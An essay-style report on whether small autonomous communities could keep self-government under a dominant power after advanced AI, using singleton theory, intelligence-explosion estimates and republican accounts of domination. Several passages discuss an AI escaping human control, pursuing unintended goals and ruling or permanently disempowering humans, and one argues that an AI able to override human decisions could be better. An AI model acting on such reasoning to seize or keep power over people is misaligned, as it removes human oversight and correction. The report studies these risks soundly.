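# Protecting Small Self-Governing Communities Under a Dominant Power After Advanced AI

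## One dominant power and the small communities under it

For about two decades, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that the technology could leave one actor far stronger than everyone else combined. The actor might be a state, a coalition of states, a small group of people or an AI system. An actor that no other actor or alliance could stop or punish is a *dominant power*. Some people would want no part in its plans, either because they object to the plans or because they want to live differently. Could the dominant power guarantee those people self-government, and could they have good reason to believe the guarantee?

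In this report, a *community* is a group that is small relative to the dominant power, has its own rules and wants to keep making them. Its *autonomy* is its power to make and change those rules, short of full independence. A *guarantee* is an arrangement for keeping that autonomy in place even if the dominant power later wishes to end it, so protection that lasts only as long as the dominant power wants it to does not count.

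Small groups have lived under much larger ones for most of recorded history, but AI might remove the larger group's dependence on other people. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on an OpenAI blog that gives the author's own views, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers and police who would cooperate and workers who would pay tax. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and data centres could produce the revenue. Small communities rarely had much leverage of their own, but they were sometimes protected because a rival empire opposed the dominant power, conscripts refused to fire, or a province withheld its taxes. A dominant power with automated forces and revenue would face none of these checks.

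### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The literature often uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own survival or supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

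The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton might not even have a ruler, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values or if one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

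The definition of a singleton allows for autonomous communities. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain a huge variety of agents with different goals, and that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so quietly that its inhabitants hardly noticed. The danger is that a bad singleton would be hard to correct. When a single state today adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions arrive, and reformers at home can point to a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton has no neighbours to put these pressures on it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce this danger. But those societies would exist only as long as the singleton allowed, a condition that political theorists call domination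 (being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it). This condition may last a very long time, since Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind-control technology could make a singleton permanently stable.

Bostrom's other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead is relative to its time, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. It also says that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A state whose missiles could ruin every rival, but whose rivals could ruin it in return, does not have a decisive strategic advantage. An actor that has the advantage need not use it, so the advantage can exist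 without a singleton. This difference matters less to a small community than it might seem, because the community already cannot resist an actor that could take over at any time.

### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one power might get that far ahead without anyone having to plan a conquest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, labels the note as work in progress from a line of research that its author does not plan to continue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

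The argument's starting assumption is that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make an AI system reliably pursue what they intend. They must then decide what it should pursue, and they typically write a *model specification*, or constitution, that states how the system should behave. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final authority to interpret the document where it is unclear, and the right to rewrite it. By default, then, the board controls how the AGI and the project's later systems behave.

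The next stage is an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress arrive within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. It also reports that, by Anthropic's own count, AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work in August with people supervising only in broad outline, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

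Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues measure this balance by the returns to research effort. Progress fades if the returns are below 1, continues at a constant rate if they equal 1, and accelerates if they are above 1. The estimates they draw on, from historical data in three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all of the research, the returns stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Those conditions are very uncertain, and the estimates rest on little data.

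Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is more cautious about the most extreme growth predictions. Standard models let capability *A* grow at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, and for any *r* above 1 they predict a vertical asymptote, with *A* passing every finite level by a fixed date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for instance, capability grows as a double exponential but remains finite at every date. An asymptote requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which training runs and experiments may not allow. Dominance doesn't require an asymptote, though. It depends on the gap between the leading system and its rivals, and Ord also notes that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

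Forethought argues that with a large enough gap, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others checked it quickly. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, stop everyone else from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains) and take control of resources in space. This list is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. The more modest conclusion is that at some point the project would decide what happens next for the world. It could give its power away, for example by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), but that would be its own choice. An organisation that makes such choices for everybody is a world government, even if it isn't called one.

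This scenario depends on the speed, scale and concentration of AI progress. Speed is how fast capabilities rise. Scale is how long the rise lasts, and so how capable the final systems are. Concentration is how far an AI project can get without outsiders. If it needs chips or machines from abroad, the suppliers have leverage over it. Forethought holds that nobody can currently rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

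A company is less likely to become a world government than a single government or a coalition is, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor and seize it. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding semiconductor parts until they got access to the model weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain, since it might include the entire chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside. Forethought favours a coalition because its members can check one another, but a broad coalition also removes checks from outside, and a small community may need both.

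An actor might also become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country could do this through economic growth alone. Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But AI could let a country turn output into more labour, and so into more output, in which case bigger economies might grow faster. The post's simplest model is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is starting output and *k* is a constant. In this model, if one economy starts at eight times the size of another, it will be 15 times the size of the other when it has doubled, and 71 times when it has grown tenfold.

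That model ignores trade. Countries that trade grow more like a single bloc, so a leader could outgrow the rest only if it began with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* estimates that a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would raise that share to about 70%. The objection it finds fairly convincing is that other countries could still copy the leader's technology. Preventing this would take a concerted national effort, at some cost to the leader's own businesses. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that spying and leaks will stop once AI systems do the research, because no humans will hold the secrets.

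Copying is the main obstacle to the military route as well. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's rate, so we can conclude very little from the size of the present gap.

The argument can fail in other places. Research may stall for lack of computing power or data, or because some tasks resist automation, or because a training run still takes three months. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues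 that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. The leader would then still have rivals it could not safely attack. Governments might also coordinate in time. If alignment fails, a dominant power other than the project could still emerge.

The argument suggests that one actor could end up beyond anyone's reach if the intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated. It does not give a probability, and the evidence above would not justify a precise one. The argument also bears on when to seek agreements to share power, because even the leader may need something from others before the explosion but may not afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that such agreements are feasible after AGI only if people work on them beforehand.

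### Three kinds of dominant power

A *state or coalition* has courts, factions and budget disputes, and a democracy also has elections, so a small community can look for allies within it. In Forethought's preferred design, several democracies would share control under an interim agreement, with fixed voting weights so that no member could gain power by multiplying its population, and with credible reassurances to countries left outside. The design is for states, and its case for a democratic coalition over a global democracy rests partly on headcount: going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and including the whole world adds only about one more. That measure gives almost no weight to a community of three thousand. Because the agreement is interim, members can renegotiate a bad arrangement, but they can also renegotiate a community's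 protection. A reader of the Forethought note also objected that citizens might come to treat every national election as a contest for control of the world, which would leave one global polity with a single point of failure.

A *small group* has far fewer insiders who could check its decisions. The members might be a company's leadership, or officials who stage a coup with AI systems that obey only them. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the number of humans whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. Forethought suggests that the chief executive of a private project could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. A community under such a group would depend on the characters of a few people and then on those of their successors. A state can also come under the control of a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes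 that a country could win an AI race, forcibly stop every other AI programme, and still become unstable at home, because exclusive access to advanced AI makes coups easier. A community might therefore sign a treaty with a democracy and later depend on a few people who never signed it to honour it.

An *AI system* could be the dominant power in two different ways. First, it might pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence that escaped human control could take the top position that states were racing for. Precedents from human politics may not help much in predicting how it would rule. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to take over the world, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain humans from exploiting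 a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems. A small community under such an AI would depend on the AI's goals happening to leave room for it.

Alternatively, the AI might govern by a written constitution. A community would then care about the wording of its protection and, even more, about who can amend it. If a board can amend it, the board is the dominant power and the AI is its instrument. If nobody can, the protection might last extraordinarily long, and so might any drafting error in it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make extreme forms of *lock-in* technologically feasible, with values or institutions fixed for a very long time.

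### Three communities and four dangers

Three invented communities will serve as examples. The *religious settlement* consists of a few thousand people who farm a valley, teach their own children and refuse to use AI. The *political enclave* is a self-governing town whose residents use AI freely but think the dominant power is illegitimate or its long-term plan is mistaken, and publish their reasons. The *experimenters* want to build new kinds of minds or institutions, such as digital people or a society whose members can merge and divide.

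They would need protection from different things.

| Community | Destruction | Seizure of resources | Absorption | Well-meant interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious settlement | Pollution or heat from industry that ignores the valley | Loss of farmland and water to data centres | Departure of the young for a far richer world | Compulsory medicine or schooling |
| Political enclave | Attack on it as a threat to the power's supremacy | Loss of chips, energy or network access | Persuasion by systems that argue better than any resident | "Correction" of beliefs that the power thinks false |
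| Experimenters | A pre-emptive strike on minds that might become rivals | Loss of computing hardware or sites in space | Technical standards that permit only approved designs | Rescue of new minds that the power thinks are suffering |

Absorption is harder to recognise than destruction or seizure, because a community can be absorbed without anyone breaking a promise. If a few more of the settlement's young people leave every year for longer, easier lives elsewhere, the settlement may eventually have no residents, even though its charter is still intact. Whether that counts as a failure of protection depends on whether the young people chose freely, which is hard to judge if the dominant power controls most of what they see and hear.

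Well-meant interference is also difficult because the power may be right. A sick child in the valley might really need the treatment, and the experimenters' new minds might really be in pain. If so, a guarantee that blocked every such intervention would leave the child untreated and the minds in pain.

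## The difference between being left alone and governing oneself

A dominant power could treat a small community very well and still decide everything important about its future. People use the word "autonomy" loosely, for that case and for much stronger ones. This section therefore separates six conditions, from weakest to strongest.

| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Survival | The members stay alive, and enough people join or are born for the group to continue. |
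| Toleration | The dominant power disapproves of the community's way of life and could stop it, but lets it continue, perhaps on conditions. |
| Non-interference | The dominant power does not block, penalise or misrepresent any option open to the community. |
| Self-government by permission | The community makes and changes its own rules, and the dominant power treats them as binding, but can stop doing so whenever it likes. |
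| Self-government by right | The community makes and changes its own rules, and the dominant power cannot end this merely by deciding to. |
| Independence | The community also answers to no higher authority and runs its own defence and foreign relations. |

Toleration is weaker than non-interference because a power can allow something and still make it expensive. For example, it could let the religious settlement keep its schools but charge a fee for every child who attends one. Self-government "by right" requires more than a legal entitlement. If the dominant power can repeal the law that grants the entitlement, the community governs itself by permission. Existing legal autonomy regimes vary in how hard they make repeal.

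The ladder combines how much a community decides for itself with how secure its decisions are. At the top, these don't always go together. A small independent state that its neighbour could quickly annex decides more for itself than a valley with an unbreakable charter, but its decisions are less secure.

### The kindly master

The step from permission to right matters most in republican political theory, a tradition that dates to ancient Rome and contrasts freedom with slavery. The philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in *Republicanism* (1997) and developed it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He argues mainly against the view, which he attributes to Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices.

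Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his discretion. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them. Roman writers made the same point about a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. For Pettit, the master's unused power is a kind of standby control, and anyone subject to it is unfree.

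Standby control can also change what people do. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably tailor his actions to his master's interests because he expects the master to step in otherwise. Similarly, the political enclave might soften its criticism of the dominant power even if that power never threatens it.

In 1997, Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that another is in a position to make. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit say that A is free to choose whether to do something to the extent that no other agent, B, has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in the choice. B might interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving A about it. B can interfere at will if doing so would involve little or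 no difficulty or danger.

Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough criterion for how much protection is enough. Under this test, people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they show it, so someone who is merely timid can pass, while a slave fails even if he is defiant.

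A and B can be organised groups as well as individuals, so the definition covers a community with a council. In *Self-determination as non-domination*, Young (2005) applies the idea to whole peoples and suggests treating the claims of indigenous peoples as the normal case rather than the exception. On this view, a self-governing people needs relations with its neighbours that both sides regulate together, rather than separation from them.

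### Can a dominant power always interfere at will?

Pettit's account leads to a short argument:

1. A dominant power can always interfere, at will, with any community under it.
2. A community that is open to interference at will is unfree, however well the power treats it.
3. So no community under a dominant power is free.

The definition of a dominant power rules out only checks from outside, so it doesn't establish the first premise, although it seems to. The community might still control how the power acts, or the power might be unable to act in certain ways.

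Pettit answers the worry that all power dominates by arguing that power does not dominate the people it affects if they control it. Simpson (2017) illustrates this in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* with a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on the man's terms. If the friend kept the key out of spite, or because he thought he knew best, he would dominate the man. A dominant power could likewise police the religious settlement's river without dominating anyone, if the settlement controlled the terms.

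It is hard to see how a few thousand people could have that control. In Pettit's account of democracy, citizens need an equal share of influence over the government and a readiness to resist if it ignores them. Without that readiness, the government could cancel their influence, so they would have it only by the government's permission. A community might have a vote, a seat on a council or a right to sue, but it could not resist a dominant power by itself.

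If the dominant power is a democracy, its own citizens might resist on the community's behalf. Lovett and Pettit note that some republicans accept a check on power exercised by others who make common cause with the weaker party. The community would then depend on a majority that might find it strange or irritating. Automating the dominant power's forces and revenue would weaken this protection too.

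The other possibility is a limit inside the power itself. Pettit does not normally count internal limits as protection, because a master can act against his conscience. But Simpson cites a 2008 essay in which Pettit allowed that an internal check could count if it made the agent unable to act, as a phobia does. An AI system might have such a limit. Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, doubts that a machine with hard-wired limits on its desires would be an agent at all. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

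Simpson thinks that protection among humans always depends on somebody's will, but he allows a possible exception: "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection." The first premise is therefore not true by definition. Whether anyone could build a machine that limits a dominant power in this way depends on whether any device can bind a power that has no rivals.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more pessimistic about control by the governed. People can contest an interference only if they can tell that it is arbitrary, and they may be unable to follow the reasoning of a far more capable governor. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements for legitimate institutions, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutional design might repair two of these, but Rost thinks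 political theory has no answer yet for the other two, one of which is non-domination. The usual checks would also weaken together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

This difficulty is smaller where anyone can see a breach. The settlement's farmers don't need to understand a superintelligence to notice machines digging up the valley. Slow absorption would be much harder for them to detect.

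### Does an unused power make anyone less free?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the second premise. They hold that another agent's power reduces a person's freedom only if that agent interferes or is likely to. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates the neighbours without making them less free. As Goldwater explains, Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether a slave suffers interference becomes a matter of likelihood, which depends on the facts about the master, a consequence Pettit finds unacceptable.

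In practice, the two sides may often reach equivalent judgements. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) considers whether this might be because they are describing the same thing or because they are describing two different things that tend to occur together.

A simple formula shows where they differ:

*P*(interference) = *P*(the power wants to interfere) × *P*(it succeeds, if it wants to)

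Carter and Kramer care about the overall probability of interference, which is the probability that the power will want to interfere multiplied by the probability that it would interfere if it wanted to. Lovett and Pettit want the second probability to be as low as possible whatever the power might come to want, however unlikely it is to change its mind. A kindly master is unlikely to want to interfere, but he almost certainly would if he wanted to.

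Over long periods, even Carter and Kramer's view gives a community reason to worry about the second factor. Suppose a dominant power has a one in a thousand chance of turning hostile each year, independently of earlier years, and nothing would then stop it. The community has about a 90% chance of getting through a century without interference, but only about a 37% chance over a thousand years.

The yearly chance of interference could be far lower if the power's values were permanently fixed. Carter and Kramer would then count the community as almost entirely free, while Pettit would still count it as unfree. Pettit's verdict is less persuasive here than it is for a human master, whose moods change and whose heirs may be cruel. But the community would need a way to know that the values were fixed.

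Niko Kolodny thinks the wrong in the relation between master and slave is subordination, an inequality of status, rather than a loss of freedom. A community could object to being subordinated even if Carter and Kramer were right about freedom. Gädeke (2019) distinguishes domination, which has a structural basis, from opportunistic power such as a mugger's. This narrower definition would still cover a dominant power, because its superiority is lasting.

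Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, but denies that this would have to be bad. Luck imagines humans, corrupted by luxury, deciding to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival them. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while one that could override them would prevent it, which Luck thinks is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for interference for the right reasons. This is a good argument for letting a power step in on certain serious grounds, but not for letting it choose those grounds as it goes along, and a community could accept the first arrangement while refusing the second.

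### Is anyone free by this standard?

Simpson's own objection is that nobody could ever have freedom as Pettit defines it. He imagines a slave with three masters, all of whom happen to be benevolent. No master could coerce the slave alone, but any two could together. The slave's safety depends entirely on their goodwill, and he would be wise to flatter them, so by Pettit's reasoning the masters dominate him. But everyone lives among people who could gang up on them, so the same reasoning implies that everyone is dominated.

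The law does not prevent domination. Citizens must be able to resist the state that enforces the law, or the state will dominate them. But if they are strong enough together to resist a state, they are also strong enough to crush any individual. So each citizen is subject either to the state or to the other citizens. Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's civic virtue. If he is right, a community under a dominant power has no special complaint, because everybody is in the same position.

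Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might act together do not yet have the ability to do so. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would each like to attack her, but could succeed only together. They can do nothing until each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, and in a healthy society it is risky even to raise the subject. Citizens can be ready to resist a coup because they share norms and organisations for that purpose. Those same norms would turn them against anyone who tried to rally them against a random neighbour. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say definitely.

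Lovett and Pettit's reply does not help a community under a dominant power. The runner is safe because her neighbours would find it hard to coordinate, whereas a dominant power already has a way of making decisions and the forces to carry them out. A coalition that needed a unanimous vote would face some difficulty, but once its members had a standing voting procedure, they would be what Lovett and Pettit call a "capable" team, which needs only a shared wish in order to act. The community can therefore reply to Simpson that its exposure is much worse than the ordinary kind.

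### A reserve, a charter and a veto

Suppose the dominant power turns the religious settlement's valley into a well-kept reserve, much as some states close off land for isolated peoples. The river is clean, a doctor comes when someone asks, and nobody tells the residents how to farm or pray. The residents are left alone, but they do not govern themselves. If they agree to keep AI out of the valley and a visitor brings it in, their agreement has no force, because only the reserve's wardens can make binding rules.

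Rost, drawing on the political theorist Andreas Follesdal, argues that it is valuable for people to decide the matters that mainly affect them, even when a higher authority would be more efficient. On this view, the residents have a reason to want self-government even though the wardens might well make better rules than they would.

Under its charter, the political enclave elects a council, raises taxes and runs courts whose judgments the dominant power enforces. The power can revoke the charter by giving notice. It hasn't done so in fifty years, but the enclave still governs itself only by permission. Before the council publishes a report attacking the power's long-term plan, a member asks how the power will react. If the answer changes the report, the revocation clause has affected the council's decision without anyone invoking it.

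The experimenters have a veto: nobody may change their charter or enter their laboratories without their consent. On paper, this gives them the kind of control that the man with the drinks cabinet had. But if they can only protest when the power ignores the veto, they too govern themselves by permission. To govern themselves by right, they need something that prevents the power from overriding them at will. The veto must also cover only their own affairs, since a veto over everyone's use of computing hardware would let them dominate others.

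### Comfortable but permanently disempowered

Some writers expect humanity as a whole to end up in something like the reserve. In *permanent disempowerment*, people survive, perhaps very comfortably, but can never regain control over the larger course of events. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post from 2025, argues that this is a likely outcome if current AI development soon leads to AGI. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping them alive and well would take very little of its resources, so even a slight concern for their welfare, perhaps acquired from training on human writing, would be enough. Humans could then live as well as their share of resources allowed, though that share would be a tiny part of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach.

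Readers objected that the balance is fragile, because an AI that cared slightly less about humans would let them die out, and one that cared slightly more would share power. One repeated an analogy in which a superintelligence leaving Earth its sliver of sunlight would give up about as small a share of its wealth as a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, and most people never receive those dollars. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that humans would survive long after losing control. The more hopeful scenario, in which humans survive without power, depends on assumptions about AI motives that nobody can yet check.

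Even if those assumptions hold, the post underestimates what people would lose. It treats their small share of resources as the only real loss, and suggests that weaker minds could still make their own decisions, just as people do under the laws of physics. But Pettit distinguishes natural obstacles from control by another agent, and a superintelligence that chose to leave people alone could choose otherwise. More galaxies would not end that dependence, and a community free of it might find a single valley enough.

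### What a guarantee has to add

Good treatment makes a dominant power less likely to want to interfere, but a guarantee has to make interference less likely to succeed if the power does want it. A second promise from the same power would not be enough, because one change of mind could end both the promise and the good treatment. The guarantee also has to protect the community's ability to make and change its own rules, which the residents of a well-kept reserve can lack even if they have every comfort.

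The members must also have good reason to trust the protection. If they don't know about it, or can't tell whether it works, they will keep wondering how the capital will react to their decisions. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible and ask only for enough to remove good reasons for fear and deference. For the religious settlement, the test is whether the protection would hold if the dominant power's next leaders wanted the valley.

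## Many ways of life or one plan for the long-term future

The religious settlement wants to keep the valley for reasons that outsiders may not share. A dominant power that thought it knew the best use of the world's resources might see every protected community as a small loss. Whether it would be right depends on whether the long-term future goes better with many ways of life or with one plan.

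### Experiments in living

The best-known argument for variety comes from John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people need to compare opposing opinions because they are fallible and most of what they take for truth is only partly true. He likewise wanted room for different "experiments of living", as long as they did not injure others, because people can prove the worth of a way of life only by trying it. He accepted that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but thought that society would stagnate without those people.

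The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar argument in a draft paper, which Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They expect most unusual moral visions to be mistaken, but value exploring them because a few may turn out to be advances, as early opposition to slavery did.

If variety is useful only as a way to find better ideas, it is a reason to protect a community only until everyone knows the result of its experiment. The experimenters have a strong case for protection by this standard. The religious settlement seems to have a weak one, since people have farmed valleys for thousands of years. But if nearly everyone else came to rely on AI, the settlement might be one of the few places where anyone could see how people live without it and compare the results.

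Mill also had an argument that doesn't depend on discovering anything. People's minds differ at least as much as the shape of their feet, so a way of life that helps one person flourish may crush another. People also develop judgement and self-control only by making choices. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are like as well as what gets done. This argument applies even to a settlement that has nothing to teach anyone, provided its members want to live there.

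Mill was defending individuals, though, and a community can suppress individuality as thoroughly as a state can. He called the rule of custom a despotism. His argument supports the settlement against outsiders who want to remake it, but it equally supports a young woman there who wants to live differently from her parents.

Mill's historical evidence is also of limited help, because it comes from a continent without a dominant power. He credited Europe's progress to its many classes and nations, which tried different paths and learned from one another. (His contrast with a "stationary" China is poor history.) Each class and nation would have liked to force the others onto its own path, but such attempts rarely had lasting success. By his account, then, Europe stayed varied because nobody was strong enough to make it uniform, whereas a dominant power would be strong enough. He already worried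 that, as social ranks levelled out, no strong group would remain with an interest in sheltering unpopular opinions.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that there are many ultimate goods, such as liberty and equality, and that they can conflict, so no single life or society can fully realise them all. If Berlin was right, a world with only one way of life would lose something valuable even if no one had made a mistake in choosing it. But this doesn't show that any particular community's values are among the ultimate goods, or that communities must govern themselves. A planner who accepted Berlin's view could assign a different good to each region.

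### Keeping the destination open

Another argument for variety is that we don't know where society should be going. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal society and build it. He recommended "piecemeal engineering" instead, which means finding the most urgent problems and solving them one at a time. In the 2026 Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill agrees that utopianism has a bad record. Generation after generation has been confident about the perfect society, and its descendants have found the result obviously wrong.

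However, MacAskill doubts that piecemeal engineering can cope with superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive at once. For example, governments may have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who only tackles the most pressing problem has no good way to make that choice, and may sacrifice the long term for a quick gain.

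MacAskill's alternative is *viatopia*, a stage at which a society may not yet know its destination but is well placed to reach a near-best future. Its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful even if the teenager doesn't yet know what career to choose. A viatopia might include material abundance, very low risks of catastrophe, many options still open, and ways of deliberating that let better arguments win. It would also need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

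One possible viatopia is MacAskill's *morally exploratory world*, which resembles Robert Nozick's and Scott Alexander's schemes for letting many communities coexist. People would choose freely among societies, and the best ones are supposed to win out over time. This approach follows from moral uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know which values are right should avoid betting everything on one set. Such a world gives small communities a chance to compete but doesn't guarantee that they will last. If the settlement's young people all freely chose to move to the city, a morally exploratory world would have worked as intended, assuming that popular societies tend to be good ones.

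### The case for one plan

MacAskill has also helped to develop the main premise of the opposing case, that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value that people could achieve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, starts from this claim. On this view, a future could be far better than the present and still fall well short of what was possible.

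Moral views that agree about today's problems may disagree about what to do with enormous power. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would think nearly worthless. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5% to 10% of what it could be.

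If the target is that narrow, people who head in different directions will mostly miss it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to sailing to a small, distant island. A ship will probably arrive if it has good navigation and a crew that wants to go there, but it may not if the crew can't agree. They add that the ship might send out smaller boats, and that the expedition can succeed without everyone reaching the island. Whether variety helps therefore depends on how much of the future has to go well, and on whether those who reach the target can persuade or pay the others to join them.

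Rivalry might also waste or destroy resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could agree early to share future resources. One of its reasons is that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go, while even two systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and trade. OscarD, commenting on the paper's EA Forum announcement (finm, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, 2026), replied that two systems could also fight, threaten each other, or use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

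OscarD would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together. Each would have some influence in its "moral parliament", a decision process in which representatives of different moral views bargain with one another. OscarD thinks a single agent could make such trades more easily than two. In a more ambitious version, the countries would agree on a process of moral reflection, train the system on Western and Chinese texts, and let it decide. Both might accept this because each presumably believes an honest process would prove its own views right. The joint system could also enforce the agreement, which two rivals would struggle to do.

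Another reader, Michael Dickens, objected that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. Even if the technology works, the result would be a singleton, with no neighbour to expose the mistake if its designers left out an important value.

A small community could also have very little influence in the parliament. If influence depended on population, a settlement of 3,000 people in a world of eight billion would have about one vote in 2.7 million. That might be enough to keep a valley that nobody else much wanted, but the superintelligence would still be making the decision for the settlers, so they would not be governing themselves.

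### Would everyone come to agree?

A single plan would be much easier to defend if everyone who thought carefully enough reached the same conclusions, because even a dictator might then work out what was valuable and pursue it. This would require most people with power to find the right moral view and be strongly motivated to act on it, under reasonably good conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that is unlikely, though they report that a surprising number of their early readers believed it would happen.

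They consider present agreement weak evidence for future agreement, partly because people have done so little moral reflection. People who agree now could diverge as they reflect more, just as two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People can also agree because dissent would hurt them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

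Ending polygamy may well have been an improvement, but the Church's change of mind is poor evidence for that, because the government would have pressed just as hard if ending it had been a mistake. A dominant power that wants to know whether its plan is good has the same problem. If every community under it came to praise the plan, the power would learn very little unless those communities could safely have criticised it.

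Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. Modern values may have spread by historical accident or because they suited industrial economies. Even if the progress was real, much of it came from oppressed groups who organised and spoke up for themselves. Some beings can't do this, such as chickens or digital minds designed never to complain.

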